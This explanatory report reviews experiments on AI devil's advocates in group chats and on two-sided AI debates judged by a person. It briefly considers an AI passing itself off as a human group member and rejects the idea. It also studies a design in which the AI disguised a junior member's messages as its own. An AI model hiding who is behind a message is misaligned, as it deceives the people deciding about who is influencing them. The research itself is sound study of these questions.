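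However, Nemeth compared people with other people, and listeners might not expect sincerity from an AI and so might not hold its absence against it. An AI could also come closer to authentic dissent if it worked out its own answer first and objected only when the group's answer was different. In the systems that Chiang and Lee and their colleagues tested, the designers instead decided in advance what the AI would oppose.

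### Opposing the majority or an AI adviser

In the reoffending experiment by Chiang and colleagues, participants worked online in groups of three. Each member read a defendant's profile with eight attributes, such as age, race and criminal history, and predicted alone whether the defendant would reoffend within two years. They then saw a forecast from an AI adviser called RiskComp, discussed the case by text chat and made their final predictions. The majority's answer became the group's decision, and a correct decision earned a bonus.

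The researchers deliberately made the adviser unreliable for some defendants by training it on data that left out Black defendants with fewer than ten previous adult offences. On the cases used in the experiment, its forecasts were right 37.5% of the time for those defendants and 62.5% of the time for the rest. Each group judged eight defendants, including two of the kind left out of the training data, so the adviser was right about 56% of the time overall. Participants had reason to expect better, because the adviser had been right 75% of the time in eight practice cases, none of which involved that kind of defendant.

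A devil's advocate running on GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model, joined most of the groups. It opposed either the majority's initial prediction or the adviser's forecast, and it used one of two styles. In the opening style, it posted three critiques of under 20 words each and then stayed silent. In the live style, the model processed every new chat message in three steps:

1. It classified the message as analysis of the case, a question or neither, and continued only if the message was analysis.
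2. It checked whether the writer agreed with the prediction that it had to oppose.
3. If so, it wrote one or two sentences that challenged the writer's reasoning.

The experiment had 350 participants in 120 groups, some of which had shrunk to two members by the end.

| What the AI opposed | Style | Groups | Accuracy compared with groups that had no devil's advocate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No devil's advocate | | 24 | |
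| The majority | Opening critiques | 23 | No significant difference |
| The majority | Live replies | 17 | No significant difference |
| The AI adviser | Opening critiques | 28 | No significant difference |
| The AI adviser | Live replies | 28 | Higher by 0.135 standard deviations (p = 0.047) |

Chiang and colleagues treat higher accuracy as a sign of appropriate reliance, which means following the adviser when it is right and rejecting its forecast when it is wrong. By that measure, only the live advocate against the adviser helped, and only slightly. For right-or-wrong decisions, its effect of 0.135 standard deviations is at most about seven percentage points, or one more correct decision in 15. The result only just passes the usual threshold of p = 0.05 and would fail a stricter one that allowed for the four kinds of devil's advocate tested.

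The experiment also does not establish that an AI adviser is a better target than the majority, because the difference in accuracy fell just short of significance in a direct comparison (p = 0.064). With only 17 groups, the test of the live advocate against the majority could easily have missed a modest benefit.

There were only two possible answers, so when the majority and the adviser agreed, both kinds of devil's advocate argued for the same one. When the majority and the adviser disagreed, the devil's advocate that opposed the adviser sided with the majority. Part of its benefit may therefore have come from encouraging groups to trust their own judgement, which is the opposite of what people usually want from a devil's advocate.

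The improvement came mainly from defendants whom the adviser's training data covered. On the other defendants, where the forecasts were worst, groups with a live devil's advocate tended to follow wrong forecasts less often, but the difference was not significant. Chiang and colleagues suggest this was because the language model had only the forecast and no information about the data behind it. Someone who knows where an adviser is weak could include this in the language model's instructions.

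Groups with a live devil's advocate arguing against the adviser were the most accurate but rated their own performance lowest, at 4.11 out of 5, compared with 4.42 in groups that received only opening critiques of the adviser. They also rated their teammates' information as less useful than groups without a devil's advocate did (3.82 against 4.41). Their discussions were about 198 words longer, and the researchers suspect that the constant argument was uncomfortable. An organisation that used a satisfaction survey to choose between these designs might well reject the most accurate one.

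Chiang and colleagues offer two explanations for the weak results against the majority. The model's arguments may not have been persuasive enough, or the challenge may have made members less confident and less willing to talk. Discussions were shorter when the live advocate opposed the majority than when it opposed the adviser, which fits the second explanation. Language models have become far more capable since GPT-3.5-turbo, so weak arguments may be less of a problem now, but a more persuasive model would not make it more pleasant for members to have their judgement challenged in front of others.

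The chat logs show other ways to gain or lose a group's attention. The live advocate sometimes corrected a misreading, pointing out, for instance, that a 21-year-old defendant was not a juvenile, and sometimes invited a particular member to speak. But it repeated itself and asked about facts that were not in the profile. One participant suggested ignoring it: "Let the devil dance by its own". The three processing steps also delayed some replies until after the conversation had moved on.

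### Supporting an outnumbered member

Lee and colleagues studied groups in which somebody already disagreed. They put 96 Korean participants into 24 groups, each with three seniors and one junior. The groups chose an employee to promote and a contractor to hire. The instructions encouraged seniors to prefer a safe option and juniors a bold one. Juniors also believed that the seniors would decide whether juniors received part of their pay, although everyone was paid the same.

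Every group made one decision without AI and the other with it. In half of the groups, GPT-4o posted a counterargument after every eight messages, first acknowledging the group's view and then gently questioning it. In the other half, the junior could also send the AI private messages. The AI reworded these and posted them as its own opinions, mixed in with its counterarguments. The interface labelled all these posts as coming from an AI, and only the junior knew that some were based on a person's messages.

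Ordinary anonymous channels hide the writer's name but still reveal that someone in the group disagrees, and the disguise was meant to hide that too. *Amplifying Minority Voices* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025), an earlier description of the system, predicted that it would increase psychological safety, the feeling that one can speak without being punished, but the experiment found the opposite. The table shows the juniors' average answers on seven-point scales and how much they typed.

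| Juniors' average | No AI | AI counterarguments | Counterarguments plus relayed messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychological safety | 4.25 | 4.08 | 3.17 |
| Feeling marginalised | 3.46 | 2.92 | 4.42 |
| Feeling of influence on the outcome | 3.54 | 4.08 | 2.42 |
| Satisfaction with the process | 3.79 | 4.92 | 2.92 |
| Satisfaction with the outcome | 3.83 | 5.08 | 3.25 |
| Messages sent | 15.0 | 13.5 | 15.2 |
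| Characters typed | 578 | 535 | 709 |

With AI counterarguments alone, juniors were significantly more satisfied and felt less marginalised, but their psychological safety and sense of influence did not change significantly. In interviews, one junior said the AI's objections made the atmosphere "more fluid", and a senior welcomed its suggestion to consider another option. With relayed messages, juniors felt significantly less safe, less influential and less satisfied than without any AI. Seniors' ratings of safety and satisfaction changed little in either case.

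The evidence that relaying raised participation is much weaker. Juniors sent no more messages than before. They typed more characters, but the increase was no longer significant after a correction for multiple comparisons. Seniors in the same groups also typed more (611 characters on average, up from 537), and the two increases did not differ significantly. It is therefore doubtful that the private channel raised juniors' participation in particular.

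The experiment also did not test whether the AI improved decisions, because neither task had a correct answer. Final choices matched the seniors' preference about 80% of the time. One junior saw little point in the AI if the outcome would be the same anyway.

*Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking*, the 2025 paper from the same laboratory, does not add independent support, because its 48 participants, in 12 groups, appear to be the half of the 2026 sample that received AI counterarguments alone. Its averages and standard deviations for psychological safety with the AI match those in the 2026 paper to two decimal places. Some of the interview remarks also appear in both papers in almost the same words, under different participant numbers.

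If so, the papers can be combined to show how psychological safety changed in each type of group. Juniors in the counterargument groups rated it 3.67 without the AI and 4.08 with it, a rise that was not statistically significant. Since the 2026 average without AI was 4.25, juniors in the relay groups would have started at about 4.83, and their rating would have fallen by more than a point and a half, to 3.17. Each of these figures comes from only 12 juniors, who answered a single question about how comfortable they felt expressing their opinions.

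### Why relaying backfired

Lee and colleagues' explanation starts with how seniors treated the AI. One senior said, "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it." Ignoring the AI hurt nobody when it had written the objection itself, but when the objection came from the junior, the junior watched the group dismiss it and could not claim it without giving up anonymity. Juniors had expected the AI to give their opinions more weight, and one reported feeling intimidated when it did not.

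The channel was also awkward to use. Juniors had to follow the discussion, decide what to say in public and what to send privately, and then wait up to eight messages for the AI to speak. They reported more time pressure than they did without the AI (4.92 versus 3.92). One complained that the AI had made an idea sound too formal. Another wondered who would be responsible if an AI message changed the decision.

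Nemeth's findings suggest a further reason, which is that a sincere objection seems to get part of its force from a person's willingness to stand behind it. Relaying presented a real disagreement as a machine's routine contribution, so authentic dissent looked contrived to the group.

The junior may also have gained little protection in return. Everyone could see which member was the junior, and juniors sent about 15 messages of their own, so the seniors probably knew or guessed where the junior stood. The disguise might be worth more to a member who has said nothing in public and would face serious consequences for disagreeing. Lee and colleagues think relaying could still be useful in groups with such members, but participants in their experiment did not face consequences that serious.

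### What the AI should oppose

When a group is reviewing an AI system's recommendation, it is reasonable to have the opposing AI argue against that recommendation. This approach produced the only significant gain in accuracy in the experiment by Chiang and colleagues, and no member has to defend a personal judgement. The opposing AI's instructions should include any known weaknesses of the system that made the recommendation.

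Many groups have no such recommendation, so the obvious target for the AI is the emerging consensus. The experiments by Chiang and Lee and their colleagues give little reason to expect that arguing against the consensus improves decisions, although an outnumbered member may feel less alone. In the 2026 hiring experiment, groups did better with an AI that argued for a specific rival candidate, although its objections may not have been the cause. In the 1991 management game, a rival plan also worked better than criticism alone. It therefore seems sensible to have the AI argue for a named alternative that members can compare with their favourite.

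When the group is already split, an AI that opposes the majority also supports the minority. One senior in a relay group thought the junior spoke more willingly because the AI seemed to be on the junior's side. A minority that was wrong would get the same support, and Lee and colleagues warned in 2025 that amplifying minority opinions without checking them could introduce new biases.

### Questions or assertions

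Both research teams relied heavily on questions. Lee and colleagues chose them because earlier research had found that questions prompt critical thinking better than direct counterarguments do. But neither team compared questions with assertions, so their experiments cannot show which works better in a group.

When dissent is contrived, listeners may discount an assertion if they know the speaker does not believe it, but a good question is still worth answering. Lee and colleagues suggest asking, before a vote, which risk would increase under option A and how the group would manage it. In a hidden profile, a question can also bring out information the AI lacks.

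Vague questions become less useful with repetition. A senior in the 2025 paper found the AI useful as a trigger at first but increasingly ignored it, and *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* recommends more specific counterarguments. An objection phrased as a question can also be inaccurate. When GPT-3.5-turbo generated questions about information that the profiles did not contain, they wasted participants' time as false statements would have. A safer approach is to state one fact that members can check and then ask what it means for their choice: "This supplier delivered late three times last year. How would we cope if that happened again?"

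### The AI's own objection or a member's

On present evidence, the AI should normally write its own objections rather than relay those of junior members. In the experiment by Lee and colleagues, AI-written objections raised juniors' satisfaction without a significant loss of psychological safety, while relaying juniors' objections made their experience worse on nearly every measure.

The argument for relaying is that somebody actually holds the objection, perhaps based on knowledge that no one else has. An organisation that tries it should give senders more control than these juniors had. Lee and colleagues recommend letting senders preview, edit and approve the wording and choose when the message appears. They also recommend that the group respond before moving on, for example with a short reply from each member. This would address the main complaint, that the group ignored what the junior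 had said.

The Delphi method is another option, and it needs no AI. All members state their opinions and reasons anonymously before any discussion. Because everyone takes part, submitting an opinion does not mark anyone as a dissenter, and a member who would otherwise stay silent has a chance to object before there is a visible majority to contradict. Collins cites a review in which Delphi groups did better than a simple statistical combination of individual judgements in 12 of 14 studies, though that comparison does not involve a devil's advocate.

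### Disclosed or hidden authorship

Disclosure has a drawback, because some seniors ignored messages they knew came from an AI. Several participants told Lee and colleagues they might have paid more attention if the messages had seemed to come from a person. Similarly, in Nemeth's experiments, identical arguments had more effect when listeners thought nobody had assigned the speaker to make them.

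Presenting the AI as a human member would deceive the people voting about who is trying to influence them, and anyone who found out would have reason to distrust later objections, including sincere ones. The expected gain in attention is also uncertain, because none of these experiments tested an AI posing as a person.

Relaying raises the opposite problem, because it hides a person behind an AI label. Lee and colleagues advise against mixing the two kinds of message unless tests in the intended setting show that members feel safer and still feel that their ideas are their own. They suggest that the group might take a message more seriously if it were labeled as coming from an unnamed human. In a group with one obvious dissenter, that label would identify the writer. The channel would protect people better if every member could use it and knew that it existed, but in the experiment only the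 junior member had access.

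## Deciding when the AI should challenge an emerging consensus

An objection can change a group's decision only if the members have started to favour something and still have time to reconsider. In a short discussion, this period may last only minutes. An AI devil's advocate therefore has to recognise agreement while it is forming, often from the members' messages alone. The evidence on how to do this comes from AI systems that join group chats rather than from AI debate, where the rules fix who speaks when.

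### Detecting agreement in a live chat

For their hiring experiment, Córdova and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-5 two separate jobs. As the evaluator, it judges whether a message would help. As the generator, it writes the message. The system works like this:

1. It checks the chat for new messages every 10 seconds.
2. When it finds one, the evaluator reads the transcript and scores three possible interventions from 0 to 100: a summary, a nudge to a quiet member and a devil's advocate objection.
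3. The system compares the highest score with a threshold of 70. At 70 or below, it stays silent.
4. Above 70, the generator writes the message that scored highest.
5. The system checks the chat again before posting. If anyone has written something in the meantime, it discards the draft and goes back to step 2.

The devil's advocate score rises when all three members agree quickly without exploring alternatives and nobody has objected or asked a critical question. It falls when members already disagree, when nobody has made a concrete proposal, when the discussion has just started, or when the AI has objected recently, for example in the last five messages. The evaluator's instructions define 60 to 70 as moderate need and 80 to 100 as strong need, so a moderate need never triggers a message.

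The following chat about the three candidates is invented, as are the scores. Ana knows their ratings for teaching and mentorship, Ben knows those for funding, and Cai knows those for research coverage.

| Time | What happens in the chat | Summary | Nudge | Devil's advocate | What the system does |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0:30 | Cai proposes C, who has an exceptional conference record. | 20 | 20 | 10 | Stays silent, because the discussion has only started |
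| 1:50 | Ben mentions that B is exceptional for funding but accepts C. Ana accepts C too. | 40 | 60 | 85 | Drafts an objection to C |
| 2:00 | Ana asks whether teaching matters. | 40 | 50 | 50 | Discards the draft, rescores the chat and stays silent |
| 2:40 | Ben and Cai reply that C still looks best, and Ana agrees. | 45 | 40 | 90 | Posts a new objection |

The AI might object, "You seem to agree on C. B is exceptional for funding. How do the candidates compare on teaching and mentorship?" It is arguing for B, the wrong candidate, because B's funding is the only strength of an alternative to C that anyone has typed. The question still helps because it prompts Ana to reveal that A is exceptional in both teaching and mentorship.

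A real committee's AI might lack the information to ask that question. In the version that wrote to the whole group, the generator's instructions listed which attributes each member had information about, but not the ratings, and few organisations could give an AI such a list.

Step 5 keeps the AI from replying after the conversation has moved on, but it also limits the AI to speaking in pauses. The median gap between messages in the experiment was 14 seconds, so if the AI took that long to respond, someone would have posted a new message about half the time. A group rushing towards agreement leaves the fewest pauses. Groups in the experiment had to talk for at least five minutes, which gave the AI time to catch up. Without such a minimum, a group could vote before the AI objected.

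### Other ways to choose the moment

The simplest alternative is a fixed schedule. Lee and colleagues had their AI speak after every eight messages so that each of the four members could first give an opinion and reply to someone else's. A schedule is easy to explain, and the AI won't stay silent because a model misjudged the discussion. But the AI speaks regardless of what the group is doing. The hiring groups exchanged 26.5 messages on average, so an AI on an eight-message schedule would typically have objected after messages 8, 16 and 24. The first objection might have come before anyone agreed, and the last with two or three messages left.

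An AI that critiques the majority view at the start of a discussion doesn't need to detect an emerging consensus. In Chiang and colleagues' experiment on predicting reoffending, which compared opening critiques with live replies, each member had already entered a prediction, so the system could determine the majority view exactly. The drawback is that the AI gives its critique before anyone has explained their reasons.

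A designer can combine the two approaches by asking members for a private preference before the discussion and again before the vote. Only the AI should see the results, because showing them to members would reveal the majority and add to the pressure on everyone else. A poll also picks up members who have said nothing. Agreement is hard to read from text, even for people. When two researchers independently coded a sample of the hiring chats, their agreement was lowest for messages that signalled consensus, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.66. (Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect.)

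Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) propose a broader trigger in *ProACT*. Their system stays silent unless it diagnoses one of eight kinds of breakdown in the collaboration. The closest to a premature consensus is a "risky commitment", in which a group moves towards a decision before resolving important risks or assumptions. Another is a "discussion loop", in which members repeat an argument without adding information. Distinguishing the two is useful because an objection may help a group that is committing too soon but may prolong a loop.

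Lee and colleagues also suggest watching for members who repeat their agreement without new evidence. This is probably a better trigger than speed alone, because a group can agree quickly after sharing everything it knows. Developers should set such triggers using conversations between people. *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (2026) found that simulated groups reached identical final answers more often than the human groups they were meant to reproduce.

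### What the hiring experiment found

Córdova and colleagues excluded 48 groups, mostly because a member had not cast a final vote, and analysed the remaining 138. A group succeeded only if it voted unanimously for candidate A. The success rate was 32.6% without the AI and 56.5% with it, whether the AI wrote to each member privately or to the whole group. Both increases were statistically significant (p = 0.022), but the sample leaves the size of the effect uncertain. The odds of success were 2.69 times as high with either AI as without one (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 6.28).

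The AI also changed what members talked about. Groups revealed an average of 1.7 of the privately held facts about A without the AI, 1.9 when it wrote privately and 2.3 when it wrote to everyone. Only the increase to 2.3 was significant. After allowing for how much they discussed, groups with private AI messages repeated commonly known facts roughly half as often as groups without AI. Both kinds of AI increased messages of agreement by nearly 60%, although the system was partly meant to slow agreement down.

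### Better decisions or more agreement?

Because success required a unanimous vote, the AI could have raised the success rate just by making groups more likely to agree. Córdova and colleagues report unanimity only as odds ratios: 4.11 for private messages and 4.75 for group messages, both relative to no AI. With 46 groups in each condition, these ratios and their confidence intervals fit only 23 unanimous groups without AI, 37 with private messages and 38 with group messages. Subtracting the correct groups shows how many were unanimous and wrong:

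| Result | No AI | Private messages | Group messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimous for A, the best candidate | 15 | 26 | 26 |
| Unanimous for a wrong candidate | 8 | 11 | 12 |
| Split vote | 23 | 9 | 8 |
| Share of unanimous groups that were right | 65% | 70% | 68% |

A unanimous group was therefore about as likely to be right with the AI as without it. Groups with the AI made slightly more unanimous mistakes, but the difference is small enough to be chance. An organisation that treats unanimity as a sign of a sound decision should not trust it more when an AI objector was present.

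The extra agreement favoured the right candidate. With private messages, 14 more groups were unanimous and 11 more were correct. But some of the split groups without AI may have voted two to one for A, the right candidate, which the experiment counts as failure. A committee that decides by majority would have chosen correctly in those cases anyway, so it might gain much less than these figures suggest. Unlike members of many committees, participants also had an incentive to agree, because they earned a bonus only for a unanimous correct vote.

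The paper's supplement allows another check, because it records how many members of each group could see, from their own information and everything typed in the chat, that A had the most exceptional ratings. All three could see this in 15 groups without AI, 12 with private messages and 19 with group messages. If groups with the same evidence had voted for A as often as they did without AI, about 15 groups with private messages and 16 or 17 with group messages would have succeeded, instead of 26. These estimates rest on small numbers, but they suggest that most of the gain came from how groups used their evidence when voting, and little from the extra facts they shared.

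Figures on who received which messages do not separate the effect of the objections from that of the summaries and nudges. Almost every participant received a summary. Devil's advocate messages reached 76% of participants when the AI wrote to everyone and 56% when it wrote privately, yet the success rates were identical. Comparing groups that received an objection with groups that did not would not isolate the effect either, because the AI chose to object to groups that were agreeing quickly. *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues, 2025) reports an earlier experiment in which neutral facilitation did not reliably improve accuracy, but the experiments differed in too many other ways to credit the devil's advocate with the improvement.

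The task was also easier than many where people might want a devil's advocate. Members began with different favourites, so the AI never had to overturn a wrong answer that everyone already held. Córdova and colleagues suggest that future studies give all members the same wrong preference. Until someone does, the experiment supports challenging a consensus that forms during a discussion, but provides little evidence about challenging one that existed beforehand.

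### Private or public messages

The two AI conditions had the same success rate, but participants preferred the AI that wrote to the whole group. They rated it higher on all eight questions about the facilitator, and the difference was significant for all but one, which asked whether it raised useful alternatives or counterarguments (p = 0.057). The largest difference was in whether they felt they were collaborating with it. Some participants who received private messages disliked that the AI told each member something different.

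*How Should the Agent Communicate to the Group?* (Do, Kong and colleagues, 2022) reached the opposite conclusion about nudges. In its experiment with 42 groups, private messages to the quietest member increased that person's participation the most, and participants preferred them. A public nudge can embarrass its target, but an objection to the group's choice singles nobody out, and everyone needs to hear it and the answers to it.

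A sensible default is therefore for the AI to nudge members privately but raise objections in front of the whole group. Microsoft's *Send and receive targeted messages in group conversations* describes a feature, in public developer preview, that would support private nudges by letting an AI agent message one person inside a group chat. Private objections may still suit members who would become defensive in front of colleagues, but they can cause confusion. In the hiring experiment, each member's private AI chose its own rival candidate, so two members could have received arguments for different people.

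### Too early, too late or too often

A reviewer can look for timing errors in the transcript:

| Error | Signs in the transcript |
|---|---|
| Too early | No two members have backed the same option. They reply that they have not decided, or ignore the objection and later agree without returning to it. |
| Too late | Members have already said how they will vote. They repeat their choice or say that the matter is settled, and nobody adds a fact. |
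| Too often | The AI objects again although nothing new has come up. Replies become shorter or stop. |

Current models are much more likely to speak too early than too late. In *When Should AI Chime In?*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026) had 89 people hold 35 group chats and then write factual messages that would have helped. For each of the 384 messages, group members marked the best moment to post it and the range of moments they would have accepted. The researchers then showed the chats to 15 AI models one turn at a time and asked when to post each message.

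The models posted 46.4% of the messages before the period that any member found acceptable, and 1.0% after it. They chose an acceptable moment 92.7% of the time when they could see the whole conversation, compared with 50.5% live. A developer who tests an AI only on finished transcripts will therefore overestimate how well it times its messages. People who had not taken part in the chats also found the live task hard, and posted 39.7% of messages too early.

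Part of the problem is that a live system has to decide whether to speak after every message. If it has a 3% chance of speaking when it shouldn't each time, it has about a 46% chance of doing so at least once in 20 messages. The models' reasoning suggests another cause. Of their justifications for speaking, 92.8% were that the message was relevant, and only 0.14% discussed waiting. A designer could require the evaluator to state what the group would lose if the AI waited a few more messages. The results may not carry over exactly to dissent, because the messages were helpful facts, and members who have just agreed may not welcome an objection at any moment.

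Making the AI more reluctant to speak creates the opposite risk, that it will let a premature consensus pass. In *Learning to GUIDE the Group*, Liu, Kuo and colleagues (2026) had a language model write and refine its own rules for facilitating discussions. The facilitator stayed silent during rapid exchanges and avoided reopening agreements. It took 24.7% fewer turns than facilitators that followed instructions written by experts, and participants reported less friction (1.42 against 1.60 on a five-point scale). The comparison was between two separate studies, so other differences may have contributed. However, the facilitator sometimes accepted a rapid consensus that the AI judge used in its training would have questioned.

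A rule that keeps a facilitator polite can silence a devil's advocate when the group most needs one. The AI should wait while a fast exchange is producing new facts and speak when the exchange is producing only agreement. A final check before the vote also helps. When someone calls for a vote, the system can briefly delay the ballot so that the AI can raise any strong objection the group has not yet discussed.

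People rate an AI lower when it speaks up too often. In *To Err is AI*, Do, Kong and colleagues (2023) tested a chat agent that made deliberate mistakes about who was contributing too little. People rated their acceptance of the agent at 2.69 when it wrongly flagged everyone and 4.96 when it flagged nobody. Yet when groups had no chance to correct the agent, they participated more if it flagged everyone. The agent was nudging people to contribute, not objecting to their views, but ratings of a devil's advocate could be skewed in the same way, because members notice an unnecessary objection but have nothing to complain about when the AI misses one. A designer who relies on satisfaction ratings may end up with an AI that rarely objects.

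Test sets can also understate how many of an AI's objections would be unwarranted in a real meeting. Yang and colleagues evaluated their system on 3,244 moments, half of which called for the AI to speak. In a real meeting, that share may be far lower. Suppose a detector flags 90% of the moments that need an objection and wrongly flags 10% of the others. On a balanced test, 90% of its flags would be correct, but only 32% would be if one moment in 20 needed an objection.

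Repeated objections can also make the AI look inconsistent. Seniors in the experiment by Lee and colleagues noticed that the AI's position shifted with the group's consensus, and they gave its arguments less weight. In the invented chat, the AI argued for B when the group favoured C. If the members then switched to B, the same instructions would make it argue against B. The designer can avoid this by limiting the AI to one objection per option, unless a member brings up a new fact.

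## Running a two-sided AI debate for a single human judge

An AI debate has fixed turns, but the organiser must still make many choices, from the wording of the two answers to the form of the verdict. Researchers have tested most of these choices on one task, with one judge at a time. The debaters read a science fiction story of about 5,000 words and argue over a multiple-choice question about it from QuALITY, a reading-comprehension test. The judge sees only what they write. On the test's hard questions, most people who had 45 seconds with the story chose a wrong answer, but everyone who read it without a time limit chose the right one. Because the stories are fiction, general knowledge rarely helps the judge.

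Two experimental papers describe the procedure in the most detail. Michael and colleagues recruited 19 people as debaters and judges, 12 of them from New York University's debate team, and also tried GPT-4 as a debater. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) had AI models, mainly GPT-4-Turbo, argue before 21 human judges and several AI judges.

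| Choice | Michael and colleagues | Khan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Turns | Both openings at once, then alternating | Both sides at once in every round |
| Rounds | Until the judge stops the debate | Three |
| Limit for each turn | 750 characters, including up to 250 of quotation | 150 words |
| Quotations | Marked as word for word from the story | Checked by software |
| Judge's questions | After every round | In one of two versions |
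| Verdict | A probability for each answer | A confidence from 5% to 95% |

### Framing the answers and assigning sides

The organiser starts with a question and two answers. In these experiments, one is correct and the other is the wrong answer that earlier readers found most tempting. An implausible wrong answer would let the judge guess the correct one without listening. It would also give one debater little to argue from, and Khan and colleagues found that models often conceded when they had to argue for a wrong answer.

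Outside an experiment, both answers may be wrong, and a debate can hide this. Elasky and Nakasako tested AI judges on problems for which two AI systems each proposed a solution. When both solutions were wrong, one judge reached the right verdict 11% of the time after a debate and 62% of the time after consultancy. They attribute this to judges concluding, after watching two confident debaters answer each other's objections, that one of them must be right. An organiser who does not know the answer should therefore allow a verdict of "neither". A question with only two possible answers, such as whether a contract permits early termination, avoids the problem.

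The organiser then assigns the sides at random. Some answers are easier to defend than others, so when Khan and colleagues compared two debaters, they ran each match twice and swapped the answers the debaters defended. For a real decision, the simplest choice is to use two copies of the same model, so that neither side can win through greater skill.

Before reading any arguments, the judge should write down a probability for each answer. The organiser can then measure the debate's effect and see whether the judge already had an opinion. In the experiment by Michael and colleagues, 91% of starting probabilities lay between 45% and 55%.

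### Turns, rounds and length

The two openings should be simultaneous, so that neither debater can build its case around the other's. After that, the debaters need to answer each other, which both experiments allowed. In simultaneous rounds, each debater replies to what the other wrote in the previous round, and neither gets the last word. Alternating turns produce more direct replies, but the second speaker can end with an unanswered claim unless the judge asks for another round. When the debaters were people, the dishonest ones often took longer to write, which could reveal the answer to the judge, so Michael and colleagues showed the judge neither speech until both were ready.

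Khan and colleagues chose three rounds because that is enough for a debater to state a case, criticise the opponent's and defend its own. More rounds did not help their AI judges, which were most accurate after one or two. Human judges are more likely to stop too early. In the experiment by Michael and colleagues, 25% of the debates that judges got wrong had ended after a single round, and 8% had ended immediately after the judge switched sides. In both cases, the debaters had no chance to answer the judge's final reasoning. An organiser can prevent this by fixing the number of rounds and adding one whenever the judge changes sides late.

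Word limits stop a debater from winning just by writing more. When Khan and colleagues told debaters to write 100, 200 or 300 words, their GPT-4-Turbo judge favoured the longer arguments. The limits also kept the comparison with consultancy fair, because both kinds of transcript contained at most 900 words.

### Quotations and the judge's questions

A judge who cannot see the story cannot tell whether a debater has invented a passage. Software therefore compares each quotation with the text and marks exact matches as verified, and the judge is told to trust only those. When Khan and colleagues removed the quotations, their AI judge became less accurate. It was most accurate when the debaters supplied only quotations, without arguments. Of the 16 human judges who answered a survey, 81% said they relied mostly on quotations.

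An exact match proves only that the words are in the source. A debater can still quote a sentence out of context, so the opponent needs enough space to quote the lines around it. Other subjects need other kinds of evidence. Michael and colleagues suggest letting debaters run code when the dispute is about a program, and a company board might give both debaters the same contract and accounts.

Letting the judge ask questions may not improve accuracy, even though the judge knows best what is still unclear. In the experiment by Khan and colleagues, human judges were equally accurate with and without questions, and AI judges were less accurate with them. An organiser who is short of time can leave questions out. Michael and colleagues allowed them partly to make consultancy a fairer comparison with debate, since questions are a judge's only protection against a lone consultant.

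### Speaking order and the verdict

AI judges can favour an answer because of where it appears. When Khan and colleagues gave AI judges the same arguments with the labels A and B swapped, some verdicts changed, most often with the weakest model. To correct for this, they ran every AI judgement in both orders. If the two verdicts differ, the organiser can treat the debate as undecided. Human judges showed little of this bias once they had arguments to read. A person cannot judge the same debate afresh, so for human judges the organiser should randomise the order for each question.

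The judge's verdict should be a probability. Michael and colleagues scored their judges with the formula

log₂(p) − 0.05t,

where p is the final probability the judge gave to the correct answer and t is the number of times the judge chose to continue. A judge who says 50% and stops immediately scores −1. A judge who continues twice and says 90% scores about −0.25 if right and −3.42 if wrong. On average, judges do best under this rule by reporting what they really believe, because bluffing loses more when they are wrong than it gains when they are right.

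Under this formula, the average score was −0.89 for debates between people, −1.20 for AI debates and −1.24 for human consultancy. In the last two cases, judges would have scored better on average by answering 50% at the start and ending the session.

The organiser can also use the judge's recorded confidence to decide which verdicts to review. In the experiment by Khan and colleagues, 65% of debate verdicts had at least 75% confidence, and 94% of those were correct. Overall accuracy was 88%, which implies that about 77% of the less confident verdicts were correct. But judges can be overconfident when they are nearly certain. In the experiment by Michael and colleagues, judges of human debates who were at least 95% sure were right only 88% of the time.

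### One debate from question to verdict

*Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) includes a short debate about a story in which an alien ship has captured several people. The question is whether the ship's main concern is to deliver them unharmed to its masters (Answer A) or to the bounty hunters pursuing them (Answer B).

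The first two rounds in the table follow the arguments and quotations that human writers produced. The third round and the judge's probabilities are invented. Unlike the judges in the original experiment, this judge cannot look at the story.

| Stage | What the judge reads | Probability of A |
|---|---|---|
| Before the debate | The question and the two answers | 50% |
| Round 1 | A's debater quotes the ship begging the passengers not to hurt themselves, because its masters would be displeased. B's debater quotes the same lines and argues that masters who want undamaged captives are probably bounty hunters. | 55% |
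| Round 2 | A's debater says that the story never mentions bounty hunters and quotes the ship: "My masters merely wish to question and examine you." B's debater says that the ship was a trap and quotes a comparison of the passengers to rabbits in a snare. | 85% |
| Round 3 | A's debater points out that anyone who wanted to study people might also set a trap. B's debater repeats the point about the trap and quotes nothing new. | 92% |

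After the first round, a judge would be close to guessing, because the ship's plea fits both answers. The error in B's case is the step from "the masters want the passengers unharmed" to "the masters are bounty hunters". A's debater exposes it in the second round by quoting a different reason for keeping the passengers safe.

No quotation can prove A's other point, that the story never mentions bounty hunters. But B's debater has the whole story and every reason to quote any mention of them. When two more rounds pass without such a quotation, the judge can reasonably conclude that the story doesn't mention them. A judge who heard only a consultant for B would have had to think of asking whether it does, and then trust the answer.

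The errors in the two large experiments fit this picture. When judges got a consultancy wrong, the most common problem was that they could not get the key evidence out of a consultant arguing for the wrong answer (52% of the cases that Michael and colleagues examined and 74% of those that Khan and colleagues examined). When judges got a debate wrong, the most common problem was that the debater with the correct answer had missed evidence or chosen it badly (46% and 67%). A debate therefore depends on the honest side finding the right passage, and a more capable debater should find it more often.

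### What to compare the debate with

The size of debate's benefit depends heavily on what the judge would otherwise have had. Khan and colleagues report the share of correct verdicts under four conditions:

| What the judge has | Human judges | AI judges |
|---|---|---|
| The question and answers only | 60% | 48% |
| Consultancy | 78% | 54% |
| Debate | 88% | 76% |
| The full story | at least 89% | 92.5% |

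For human judges, debate looks 28 percentage points better than no AI help but only 10 points better than consultancy. The first comparison tests whether listening to the AI systems is useful at all, and the second tests whether adding an opponent is useful. People judging debates lost very little accuracy compared with people who had full access to the story. Two of the human figures are less solid. The 60% accuracy without AI help came from a separate experiment with 24 different questions, so some of the 28 points may reflect easier or harder questions. The 89% accuracy with full access came from earlier research on the same test.

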